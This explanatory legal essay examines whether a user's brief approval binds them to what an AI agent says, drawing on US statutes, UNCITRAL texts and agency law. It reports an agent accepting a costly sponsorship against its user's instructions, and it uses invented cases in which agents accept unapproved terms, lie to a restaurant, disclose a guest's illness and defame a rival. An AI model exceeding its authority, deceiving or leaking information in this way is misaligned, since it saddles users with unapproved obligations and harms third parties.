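# Does a user's one-word approval make them responsible for what their AI agent then says?

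## What a user approves and what the agent adds

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as writing to a colleague or negotiating a price. Many agents ask before they act, and the user answers with a tap or a single word. The agent then composes most of what it says to other people. It may make a promise, get a fact wrong or repeat private information. How far the user is responsible for these statements is unsettled, partly because much of the relevant law developed around human intermediaries and only partly fits software.

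One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small technology company in San Francisco, asked his AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business leaders and policymakers in Davos, Switzerland. While he slept, the agent looked up people connected to the event, texted them, and secured a slot after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. In return, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which went against Heyneman's original instructions. When he told the organisers he didn't have the money, they threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend. The New York Times reported the story in March, in an article that also appeared as The Star's *AI agents*.

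Heyneman had delegated a task to the AI agent, but he had not approved the sponsorship it accepted. He was asleep at the time, and nobody had shown him the price. The organisers pressed him to pay, so they clearly thought the acceptance had some force. But the dispute ended with a smaller payment and no judgment, so it is weak evidence of whether he ever owed the 24,000 francs.

It is also unclear whose mistake it was. Andrew Lee founded Tasklet, the service Heyneman used. He says in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Lee has an interest in that explanation because it puts some of the fault on the customer. But he told the New York Times that the software should be free to draft emails and be stopped from sending one until the user has checked it, a safeguard that has to be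 built into the product.

### The restaurant call

Because Heyneman never had the chance to approve or reject anything specific, this section uses an invented case to show how a user's approval affects their responsibility for what the agent says.

A user wants to take a large party out. The AI agent writes, "I'll call the restaurant and arrange dinner for 20 on 14 March. Go ahead?" The user answers "yes", expecting to pay about €1,200, or €60 a head. On the phone the AI agent does four things:

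- (a) It accepts a minimum spend of €2,000, with a €500 deposit that the restaurant will not refund.
- (b) It tells the restaurant that the group is a registered charity, which is false.
- (c) It reveals that one of the guests has an illness.
- (d) It says that a rival restaurant poisoned its customers.

The user neither wrote nor saw any of this improvised content beforehand. Under the minimum spend, the party pays €2,000 even if it eats and drinks only €1,200 worth, and it loses the €500 if the dinner doesn't happen. Still, restaurants do ask large groups for such terms, and someone who asks another to "arrange dinner" might expect them to come up. It is much harder to see the charity, the illness or the poisoning as part of arranging dinner. The people who stand to lose also differ. The restaurant hears the lie about the charity and may act on it, whereas the sick guest and the rival restaurant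 are not on the call and have agreed to nothing.

The question the user answered included a purpose, a number of guests and a date, but no price. It also did not make clear whether "arrange" meant finding out what was on offer or closing a deal, and the user may not have noticed the difference.

If the user had sent a human assistant to make the call, the assistant would be a legal agent, a person with power to change somebody else's legal position by acting for them. The user would be the principal, the person for whom the legal agent acts, and the restaurant would be the counterparty, the business on the other side of the conversation. If the assistant had the power to book, the restaurant's contract would be with the principal, who would owe the money. Agency law has one kind of authority for the power the assistant really had and another for the power the restaurant could reasonably assume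 the assistant had.

An AI agent is not a person and has no money of its own, so it is not a legal agent, and the user is a principal only by analogy. Users readily draw this analogy. Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley who lets his AI agent text friends and restaurants, remarks in the article The Star carried that human employees make mistakes too. But an AI agent also has a provider, the company that builds or runs it, and a human assistant has no equivalent. The provider writes the question to which the user says yes, and so decides how much the user learns before answering.

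### Approval before the words exist

A user who approves a finished email, invoice or order has had a chance to remove any false statements before anyone else sees it, whether or not they took that chance. Advance approval is given before the AI agent's words exist, so the user can approve the task, perhaps with conditions, but not the wording.

In a live conversation, a user can mostly only give approval in advance, because the other speaker determines much of what happens. If the host says that a table for 20 comes with a minimum spend, the AI agent could not have shown the user its answer beforehand. It could ask the host to wait while it consults the user, which is practical for a single decision, such as the deposit. But nobody could hold a conversation in which one side sought permission for every sentence. The charity claim, the illness and the poisoning story are the kind of thing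 an agent says between decisions, when no one would think of stopping to ask.

Writing allows longer delays than speech. Heyneman's AI agent negotiated by text message, and a businessman who had to wait until morning for a reply would hardly have found it strange. There was time for Heyneman to approve a draft before it was sent, but his setup did not require his approval.

Products now on sale use both kinds of approval. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, AI agents inside ChatGPT that run continuously on their own cloud computers and work towards goals the user has set. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that one early tester's dot found he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes a demonstration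 in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner and suggests two deliveries with prices. Once the user has picked one, the dot shows the order details and waits again. In both examples the user approves a finished text.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November, applies the same principle to money. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with something like Face ID or a fingerprint. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed the AI agent to buy. The service began with US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan, and on 2 December OpenAI extended it to US Plus subscribers, still with the user's approval for purchases (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

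This is about the furthest any consumer product has gone beyond a bare "yes". A user who has seen a total of €2,000 and approved it with a thumbprint will struggle to claim that the price was a surprise. But the check covers only the purchase, not the conversation that led up to it. If an AI agent had won a discount by posing as a charity, the user would see only the lower total.

Dots must also work under advance approval, because they are meant to carry on without supervision. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give dots goals and define what they may do on their own. Keverenge notes that settings called Custom Rules can block particular actions or make them wait for approval. Actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review. Riley adds that OpenAI still tells users to look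 over consequential work themselves because dots "can still make mistakes".

The two kinds of approval are easy to confuse, as an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* shows. A dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user may well see the request before approving it. But if the shop then asks about the television's condition, the user's approval came before that question, so the dot's answer will be improvised content unless it checks with the user again.

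Advance approval matters most for phone calls. Steele (2026) reports in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* that in November 2026 Google gave Tasks, a feature of its Gemini assistant, the ability to call businesses, schedule appointments and make purchases. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) describes the procedure for calls. Before dialling, Gemini shows the user the number and the information it will share. The user can add that half past seven is also acceptable, or that Gemini should not book if only an outdoor table is available. If the restaurant asks for something outside the plan, Gemini ends the call and reports back to the user. It cannot give a card number or pay over the phone. Afterwards the user can read a summary and a transcript.

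An AI agent that followed those rules would have checked with the user about the €500 deposit and kept the guest's illness private unless the user had seen it among the details to share. But GeekRadar is relaying Google's account of how the system should behave, which is weaker evidence than a record of actual calls. The rules would also help less with the charity and the poisoning. A plan can list what an agent may accept and disclose, but hardly anyone would think to add that the agent must not invent a crime.

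The Singapore company AI Rudder sells a similar service, CALL-E, which places calls on behalf of other AI agents. The company's press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (2026), says that "a call can't be unsent" and that the remedy is for the user to approve the exact plan. After the call, the user gets a report of what the parties agreed, with supporting lines from the conversation. In the release, AI Rudder's chief executive, Teng Ren, imagines an AI agent trying to move a booking. The host begins "Tuesday at…" and pauses to check, and the agent cuts in with "Great, Tuesday it is", accepting a time she never gave. The user in this example approved the call, and perhaps even Tuesday, but that approval left open how the agent would respond to the host's pause.

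Advance approval will probably become more common, even for payments. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, welcomes this. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), she argues that an AI agent that needs permission for every purchase only speeds up checkout, and that users will come to approve general instructions instead of single transactions. She imagines a family that gives its AI agent $5,000 to plan a holiday. The AI agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own AI agent that drops the checked bags. The family had authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the AI agent ordered. "Authorization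 to spend is not authorization to judge," Wagman writes. Her example covers only bad bargains, but an AI agent that talks to people can also lie to them or about them, which a spending limit doesn't prevent.

### What "responsible" can mean

People who ask whether the user is responsible for the restaurant call may be asking whether a contract binds the user. If it does, the user owes the restaurant what the AI agent promised, and the restaurant can keep or claim the €500 even if nobody behaved badly. People may instead be asking about liability for harm, the duty to compensate someone for an injury. That duty does not depend on a deal. The rival restaurant, for example, made no agreement with the user but may still want damages from somebody if its customers stay away. Or people may be asking about blame, which is whether it is fair to criticise the user for what happened, regardless of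 who pays.

Whether a user owes money for a call and whether they deserve blame for it can have different answers. A user who took every reasonable care could still owe the deposit. A user who knew that this AI agent tended to make up stories, and let it call anyway, would deserve some criticism for the poisoning claim even if the rival never heard of it and nobody lost money. "I only said yes" may therefore excuse a user from blame even when they still have to pay.

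When an AI agent stays within its budget but departs from what the user wanted, Wagman counts five parties who might bear the loss. The user may have been unclear, and the provider's model may have misunderstood. The seller's own AI agent may have pushed through a worse deal. A platform decided which offers came first, and a payment company moved the money. Wagman says no current rule determines which of them is responsible. In a phone call between an AI agent and a restaurant, fewer parties could be responsible, and there are three main views on who is.

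On one view, the user is bound by everything the AI agent says on the call, because the user had it make the call. On another, the user is bound only by what they approved, which for the restaurant call means a dinner for 20 on 14 March and perhaps the ordinary terms that go with one. On a third, the provider should answer for what the agent adds, because the provider built an agent that improvises and wrote the question the user answered. These views can be combined. For example, a court could make the user pay the restaurant its €500 and then let the user recover the money from the provider.

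## The view that whoever approves is bound by whatever the agent says

On the strictest of the three views, a user who says "yes" is bound by whatever the AI agent then agrees to. The reasoning is older than software that can talk, and lawmakers have been writing it into statutes and treaties since the 1990s. The result may still seem harsh to someone who expected a bill of €1,200.

### The case for binding the user

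Nobody can sue a program, so its promises must belong to some person or to no one. The simplest way to identify that person is to treat the program as a tool. The official comments to the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) describe a program that someone uses to deal with others as "a tool of that person". Under the comments, whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has "no independent volition of its own". UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, starts from a similar principle in the guide to its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which is that a party using an automated system in trade bears the risk of what the system produces.

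The restaurant also has a fair claim to protection. The host hears only a caller who wants a table for 20 and accepts a €2,000 minimum, and she has no way of knowing that the user had €60 a head in mind. If that private figure could cancel the deal, she would have to ring the user before turning away another party for 14 March, and there would be little point in using an AI agent. The user could have prevented the problem by adding one sentence, such as "nothing over €1,500".

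Finally, the user chose this way of booking and benefits from it. Suppose the AI agent had talked the host down to €45 a head. The user would want the restaurant to honour that price, and could hardly argue that the agent's words counted as the user's own only when they lowered the price. A rule that let users keep the good deals and drop the others would leave restaurants bearing the risk of software they did not choose, and they would soon stop taking the calls.

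### The American statutes

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts laws for US states to adopt, approved UETA in 1999. The act has force only where a legislature has enacted it. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's commentary, every state except New York has done so, as has the District of Columbia. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for example, repeats UETA's rule on automated transactions almost word for word.

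The Act's term for the software is "electronic agent", which covers a program "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records or performances", wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". Under Section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A contract can also arise "by the interaction of an electronic agent and an individual", including an individual acting for someone else, like the host on the restaurant call.

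The drafters' main example of a person dealing with a program is a customer clicking through a company's website. The roles are reversed on the restaurant call, where the customer has the program and the business has the human being, but the wording of section 14 doesn't exclude that. The words about nobody being aware appear only in the rule for two programs, but the official comment covers both cases. Under that comment, a contract does not fail for lack of human intent at the moment of contracting, because the intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". The plainest support for the strict view in these texts is in the Act's preface, where the drafters wrote that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a person reviewed the particular transaction.

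Section 9 covers attribution, the legal step of treating a machine's act as a particular person's. An electronic record is "attributable to a person if it was the act of the person", and under the comment, an owner's acts include those of their electronic agent. For example, if someone programs a company's computer to order goods when the stock figures fall within certain limits, the purchase order is the company's even though nobody there typed it.

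Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in 2000 for transactions that affect interstate or foreign commerce. Under section 7001(h), in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a contract "may not be denied legal effect, validity, or enforceability solely because" an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act is binding law nationwide, though a state that enacts UETA may replace the federal section with its own version. New York has not adopted UETA, so the federal rule matters most there.

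### The international texts

Article 12 of UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) bars anyone from treating a contract between an automated system and a human being as invalid merely because "no natural person reviewed or intervened in each of the individual actions" that the system performed. The Convention dates from 2005 and, according to UNCITRAL, entered into force in March 2013. It binds only the states that have joined, and 18 had done so when the Model Law appeared in 2024.

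Its scope is also narrow. It covers parties with places of business in different states and excludes contracts for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't apply to a private dinner. Heyneman's sponsorship in Davos, a cross-border business deal, is closer to what the drafters had in mind. But neither the United States nor Switzerland had joined by May 2025, according to a status table from that month (UNCITRAL, 2025).

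Under article 7 of the Model Law, any attribution procedure that the parties have agreed on comes first. A diner and a restaurant that have never dealt with each other won't have one, so the action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". Attribution does not fail "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected", so a user can't deny that the acceptance was theirs just because they never imagined the agent would agree to it.

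In the guide, UNCITRAL identifies the person who "uses" a system as the one with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively and in light of all the circumstances. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited from the action. The purpose of the contract and the customs of the trade may matter too. The person need not have known about the individual steps.

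On the restaurant call, most of this points to the user, who started the AI agent and wanted the dinner, but control points at least partly to the provider. UNCITRAL was aware of that difficulty. Its earlier texts assumed that the parties ran their own systems or had someone run them on their behalf, whereas the Model Law assumes that people also use systems that other companies run and over which they have little control. UNCITRAL still kept use as the test, and left any claim the user may have against the provider to other law.

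The Model Law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended it to states in December 2024, but it isn't clear that any state has adopted it, so for now it is better evidence of what trade lawyers think than of what users owe. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a project to help Commonwealth states take up this and UNCITRAL's other recent model laws. More than 90 states enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, so article 7 could spread widely.

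### What "attributable" leaves open

The condition in the E-SIGN Act makes the rule much weaker than it seems. A contract made through software stands if the software's action is "legally attributable" to the user. But the user and the restaurant would be arguing about whether a €500 deposit is legally attributable to someone who said yes to "arrange dinner for 20". Section 7001(h) contains no test for deciding this, so a court would have to find one elsewhere.

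UETA has the same gap. Its preface says that the user is bound, but also that attribution "is left to law outside this Act", and the comment to section 9 adds that the section doesn't alter the existing rules. These statements are consistent because the drafters were only trying to defeat the objection that a contract is void if no human looked at it. They were not deciding how much a person agrees to by switching a machine on.

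Their examples support this. An employee who types the company's name on an order acts "pursuant to authority", and the computer that buys stock stays within limits that somebody set. Neither example covers an employee who had no authority or a computer that exceeded its limits. Content that the agent improvises is closer to those two cases.

The drafters assumed a program that could act only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming", but they thought that electronic agents might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts might then interpret the definition accordingly. Such agents now exist. Nothing in the comment suggests that an autonomous program would bind its user less, but autonomy does weaken the tool argument, which rests on the tool having no volition. The argument is weaker even if the AI agent has no will of its own, because the agent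 chooses among terms the user never considered, such as a minimum spend.

The user's intention is also difficult to find in "the programing and use of the machine" when the machine is an AI agent. The carmaker in the drafters' main example decides what its computer will order and then relies on it to do so. With an AI agent, the provider does nearly all the programming and the user operates it. The comment to section 9 attributes a record to "the person operating or programing the machine", and for an AI agent those may be two different people.

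Even a clear answer on attribution wouldn't settle what the user owes. Attributing the acceptance to the user means that it came from the user and not from the software. Article 7(4) of the Model Law leaves untouched any rule on "the legal consequences of attributing an action", and UNCITRAL describes attribution as ordinarily a preliminary step before liability rules apply. Under UETA, the effect of an attributed record also depends on the context and on other law. The user may still be able to avoid being bound under the law of mistake, or under special provisions such as the Model Law's optional article 8 and section 10 of UETA.

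The strict view also treats users of software worse than people who send a human assistant. Agency law has long recognised that an assistant who exceeds their authority does not automatically bind the employer, but the strict view would make the user of an AI agent honour everything it said. UNCITRAL designed the Model Law so that the law would not treat a contract differently just because a machine took part, and the guide expressly leaves agency law in place. A supporter of the strict view could reply that a human assistant who goes too far can be made to pay, while a program cannot. That is a reason for somebody to pay, but a weaker reason for it to be the user when there is also a provider.

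### Whether a "yes" counts as review

These rules were written for unattended software, but the user in the restaurant case did say yes. That yes may count as an individual's review of the step, in which case the AI agent was not an "electronic agent" and the rules don't apply.

The problem with this argument is timing. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§ 7006. Definitions*, depends on whether anyone reviewed or acted "at the time of the action or response". The user gave approval before the call, and only the AI agent was there to answer when the host named the minimum spend. The UN Convention's definition similarly depends on whether a person reviews the system "each time an action is initiated". For the Model Law, UNCITRAL chose wording under which human oversight alone doesn't stop a system from being automated.

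UETA's definition has no timing requirement, so the argument is slightly stronger there. But the comment describes an electronic agent as able to deal with other people, once a party has activated it, "without further attention of that party". Advance approval looks much more like activation than review.

The result changes if the user approves a finished text. When one of OpenAI's dots prepares an invoice and its user reads it before it goes out, the ordinary rules for a letter one chooses to send are enough. The same would be true of the €500 deposit if the AI agent had asked the host to wait and checked the figure with the user. So the user gains little by calling the "yes" a review, since that would mean they personally approved what followed. Otherwise, the rules for unreviewed software apply.

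The restaurant also shouldn't read too much into the user's "yes". UETA's comments treat a click on "I agree" as an electronic signature, and a supporter of the strict view might treat the user's approval the same way. But in the drafters' example, the website visitor could see the conditions before clicking, while the user saw no conditions before approving the AI agent's action. The "yes" shows that the user set the agent going, but not that the user agreed to a minimum spend or a deposit.

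### From electronic records to a phone call

All this assumes that the rules apply to speech, which is not obvious. UETA governs electronic records and signatures that relate to a transaction. A record is information in a tangible medium, or in an electronic or other medium from which it can be retrieved. That includes voicemail and audio recordings, but not spoken words that people only remember.

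A call by an AI agent often leaves a recording or transcript. Google's Gemini, for instance, gives its user a transcript. A court could treat the recording or transcript as the electronic record and apply sections 9 and 14 to it, or it could decide that the contract was oral and that the transcript is only good evidence of it. The definition of an automated transaction helps the restaurant somewhat, because it includes dealings "by electronic means" as well as by electronic records, and a phone line is surely electronic. But the definition can't easily widen the scope of the whole Act, which covers only records and signatures.

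UETA also requires each party to have agreed to deal electronically, though their conduct can show that agreement. A user who sends software to make a booking has plainly agreed, but the host has only answered the phone, perhaps without realising that the caller is a program. The drafters wanted courts to read this condition generously, so answering a business line and taking a booking may well be enough.

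The E-SIGN Act's exclusion of oral communications does not affect its rule on electronic agents, which covers a "contract or other record". Under the exclusion, neither an oral communication nor a recording of one qualifies as an electronic record "for purposes of this subsection", and that subsection concerns the information that businesses must give consumers in writing. The international texts fit speech better. Both rely on the concept of a data message, which is information "generated, sent, received or stored" by electronic or similar means. A computer generates an AI agent's voice, so the agent's speech can count as a data message even if it is not stored.

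If a court held that the call fell outside UETA, the restaurant would not lose much. UETA's drafters wanted to remove obstacles to electronic dealing, and they stressed that it was not "a general contracting statute". People booked tables by telephone long before UETA appeared in 1999. The restaurant would still have to show under ordinary contract law that the AI agent's acceptance was the user's, but UETA leaves most of that question to ordinary law too.

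### California's ban on blaming the AI

The electronic contracting rules have little to do with the guest's illness or the poisoning story, since neither is a term of a deal. Both are matters of liability for harm, where the strict view can draw on a newer statute, California's AB 316. The governor signed it in October 2025, as the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and the law firm Baker Botts says it took effect on 1 January 2026.

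California Civil Code section 1714.46 applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The word "used" seems to include a private person whose AI agent makes a call, since it isn't limited to companies that profit from AI, though the bill's backers talked mainly about those companies.

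Under the statute, a defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on "causation or foreseeability", and may offer evidence that any other person or entity was at fault. Technology and business groups had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all such evidence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case. The Senate nevertheless amended the bill in September to clarify its effect on defences and evidence, as the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) notes.

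If the rival restaurant sued the user in California over the poisoning story, AB 316 would bar the user from arguing that the AI agent had made it up by itself. The user could still argue that nobody would have foreseen such a remark, or that the provider was at fault for building an agent that makes them. The law removes one defense but creates no new liability. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that defense, and the example it gave of an attempt was Air Canada's, in a Canadian dispute over a chatbot's promise.

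The statute is less useful to the restaurant that wants its deposit. A business claiming money under a contract is saying that the user made a promise and should keep it, which isn't obviously an allegation that AI harmed the business.

### The minimum spend and the deposit

Suppose the user cancels the dinner and the restaurant asks for the €500. The user might first object that no human on their side agreed to a deposit. If UETA covers the call, section 14 defeats that objection, and ordinary contract law would probably give it little more support. The user might then say that the deposit was the AI agent's doing. Treating the program as a tool answers that, as would article 7 in any state that had enacted it. The user was using the agent to arrange a dinner, and being surprised by the terms isn't enough to avoid them.

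Section 14 leaves it to ordinary contract law to decide whether those terms became part of the user's bargain. The restaurant has a good case that they did. The host stated the terms aloud, the caller accepted them, and the host had no reason to suspect a lower limit. Such terms are normal for a large group, so the user can't say the request was bizarre.

But this case is persuasive largely because its terms are ordinary, and the strict view applies whatever the terms are. If a "yes" binds the user to whatever the agent says, it also binds them to a €20,000 minimum, or to the same dinner every Saturday for a year. The host couldn't have seen the user's private limits in those cases either, and the AI agent would still be a tool. Hardly anyone would hold the user to such a deal, and none of the statutes requires it. So something other than the "yes" must limit what the user is bound by, most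 obviously what they asked the agent to do.

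## The view that the user is bound only as far as the approval reached

Long before AI agents existed, some assistants made unexpectedly expensive deals for their employers, and common-law courts asked what authority the assistants had. On a more moderate view of the restaurant call, a court should ask the same about an AI agent. The user would then owe only what the "yes" covered and anything else the restaurant could reasonably believe it covered because of something the user did.

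American lawyers usually look up these rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. Courts cite it often but are free to depart from it, because no legislature enacted it. The main sections appear in the Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006).

### Authority that the principal gave

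Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe the principal wants them to do so. That belief must be based on what section 3.01 calls the principal's "manifestation", meaning the words or conduct that conveyed the wish. If an employer tells an assistant to book the upstairs room at the Swan on Friday for €300 and the assistant does so, the employer owes €300, even if they hoped for a discount but never mentioned it.

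Few instructions are that complete. Section 2.02 therefore extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the legal agent "reasonably understands" the instructions and objectives when deciding what to do. Lawyers call this implied authority. In Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law-school text, a driver taking a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, though nobody mentioned it, but may not sell a house.

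Another example in the same text is closer to the restaurant call. Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase agreement because that is how such books are usually bought. But the seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, and has added a clause that sends any claim Paul has over the old bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign that version, and the seller can't enforce it against Paul. An agent's authority to sign an agreement therefore doesn't cover every term the other side might add.

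Section 2.02 also sets out how to judge what is reasonable. If the legal agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. If not, the test is how a reasonable person in the legal agent's position would read the instructions in context, bearing in mind the duty to serve the principal's interests.

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, give an example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). At three in the afternoon, a boss tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to spend the $150, because the job was urgent and the boss had not said how to do it. A boss who leaves the method open may regret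 it later but still has to pay for a reasonable choice.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an earlier version of the example, in which the boss sets a limit of $100 and the assistant spends $150. If the extra $50 falls outside the assistant's authority, the assistant has to pay it.

### Authority that the counterparty could assume

Principals sometimes have to honour deals they forbade because their legal agent had apparent authority. Under section 2.03, a legal agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that the authority exists and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". Actual authority depends instead on the legal agent's own reasonable belief, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains.

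*Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the Restatement, discusses two American cases that show how far this goes. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), Edison's company hired singers for recitals at which audiences could compare a live voice with a recording of it. The company had authorised its booking agent to promise the singers payment only out of what each recital earned, but he promised them payment without conditions, which was normal in the music business. The court held the company to his promise because no singer would have suspected a restriction that was "unheard of" for recitals.

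The other case, *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, dates from 2006. A man named Albert Arillotta emailed a railway company about buying old railcars for scrap, using an address with Recovery Express's domain name. He took the railcars away, and his cheque for about $115,757 bounced. The railway company sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address, and lost. The court reasoned that an email address shows some connection between a company and the person who uses it, but not authority to buy railcars. Otherwise, even a night watchman with a company email address could bind the company.

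Nearly everything the railway company believed about Arillotta came from Arillotta, which was a problem for the company. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, available to federal judges in the western United States, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent".

### Why the rules apply only by analogy

None of this law was written for software. Under comment e to section 1.04, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". DeMott explains that a legal agent must be a person who can hold rights and owe duties. She classes an "electronic agent" with typewriters, calculators and fax machines.

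This helps the strict view. In DeMott's account, a program that malfunctions in ways its user never anticipated has the same consequences for the user as any other faulty machine. She expressly rejects the comparison with an employee who goes off on a "frolic", for which the employer is not liable. A user who says that the AI agent exceeded its authority is making that comparison, but on DeMott's account the agent is a machine and, like a fax machine, has no authority to exceed.

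However, DeMott was writing about programs that made deals within constraints someone had coded. The comment calls programs instrumentalities only "at present", and Kolt reads this as allowing a different rule once the technology changes. He also thinks it is no longer accurate to describe a machine as simply following its programming. Once software chooses between terms, as an AI agent does when it accepts a minimum spend, it seems sensible to ask whether the choice fell within what the user wanted.

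Kolt collects the views of scholars who disagree about whether agency law suits AI agents. Matthew Scherer argues that it suits autonomous software well because it already accounts for legal agents having discretion and sometimes acting against instructions. Anthony Bellia replies that nobody would recognise the result as a principal-agent relationship. Simon Chesterman's criticism poses the biggest problem for the moderate view. He points out that agency law frees a principal from responsibility for unauthorised acts on the assumption that the legal agent can be held responsible for them, and an AI agent can't. An article in Communications of the ACM supports giving sophisticated programs full status as legal agents, to protect "those that employ and interact with them".

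Desai and Riedl prefer to use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, without treating software as a legal agent. Software with that status might in time acquire legal personhood, and companies could then hide behind it. In their 2025 paper they argue that lawyers and engineers have been working on the same problem, which is how to handle what instructions leave out. A principal can't list every acceptable act, and a programmer can't write down a complete objective. Lawyers use implied authority to fill the gap, and engineers use value alignment, the effort to make software act in keeping with human values. They apply this to a user who sends an AI agent to buy groceries just after an outbreak of bird flu. The user presumably wants eggs at the best price, but it isn't obvious whether the agent should still buy them when the best price is very high.

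The analogy helps identify the right question, but that doesn't mean a court should use it to decide who pays. Desai and Riedl are mostly advising engineers on what to build. Kolt is similarly cautious, using agency law to think about AI agents without examining how it would apply to them in court.

In *Agents Aren't Agents*, Cheong and co-authors argue that comparing AI agents to human agents harms consumers. The companies that train, host and adapt the model all give it rules, and a developer's instructions can override the user's. Yet people who hear the word "agent" may suppose that the software owes them loyalty, as a human representative would. The same request can also produce different actions on different days, so "neither principals nor counterparties can confidently infer authority".

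The point about loyalty is a good reason not to trust an AI agent as one would a lawyer, but it does little to weaken the moderate view, because a court can decide what the user's words authorized without assuming that the software owed the user anything. Variation between runs is a bigger problem for the view. A legal agent's authority depends partly on what they understood, and an AI agent may treat the same "yes" as permission to pay a deposit in one run but not in another.

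A court could deal with that by asking what a reasonable human assistant would have understood from the same words, rather than what the software understood. Section 2.02 already uses such a test when the legal agent doesn't know what the principal meant. The court could treat what the AI agent "knew" as the information it had, such as an earlier message in which the user mentioned €60 a head. Kolt points out that determining what an AI agent knows is an open scientific problem, but a court can read a chat history without solving it.

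### Older cases of approval without the details

Some older disputes involved people who approved a task or document before anyone settled the details. These disputes may be better guides to a one-word "yes" than the general rules.

Permission to negotiate often doesn't include permission to agree. In the textbook chapter *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, Sam appoints Alberta, a property broker, to find a buyer for his land at a price of at least $150,000. She finds Bob, who will pay $160,000, and signs the contract of sale. Sam isn't bound, even though the price is above his minimum, because he appointed her only to find a buyer. Similarly, in American courts, a lawyer hired to run a lawsuit generally can't settle it unless the client authorises the settlement. English courts more readily let the other side rely on a solicitor's agreement to settle, so whether the client is bound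 depends partly on what people in the agent's role usually have power to do.

Someone who signs a form with blanks in it is in a weaker position. In *United Dominions Trust v Western* (1975), a man buying a car on credit signed a finance company's form and left the dealer to fill in the figures, and the dealer entered figures he had not agreed to. The English Court of Appeal held him to the form because a person who signs a blank document takes the risk of what goes into it unless he can show that he was careful.

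In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the American law professor Karl Llewellyn considered customers who accept a complete printed form without reading it. He argued that such a customer specifically agrees to the few terms the parties discussed and to the general type of deal. The customer gives only a "blanket assent" to the rest of the form. This assent covers ordinary terms, but not unreasonable ones or any that undercut what the parties discussed.

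The blank form differs from a one-word "yes" in two ways, although it at first seems the best match because in both cases somebody approves first and somebody else supplies the content. The finance company lent money because it had a document with Western's signature, whereas the restaurant never sees the user's "yes". Western must also have seen that the figures were missing, but the AI agent's question had no empty box for the price. The broker's case helps to decide whether the AI agent could close a deal at all, but not which terms the deal could contain.

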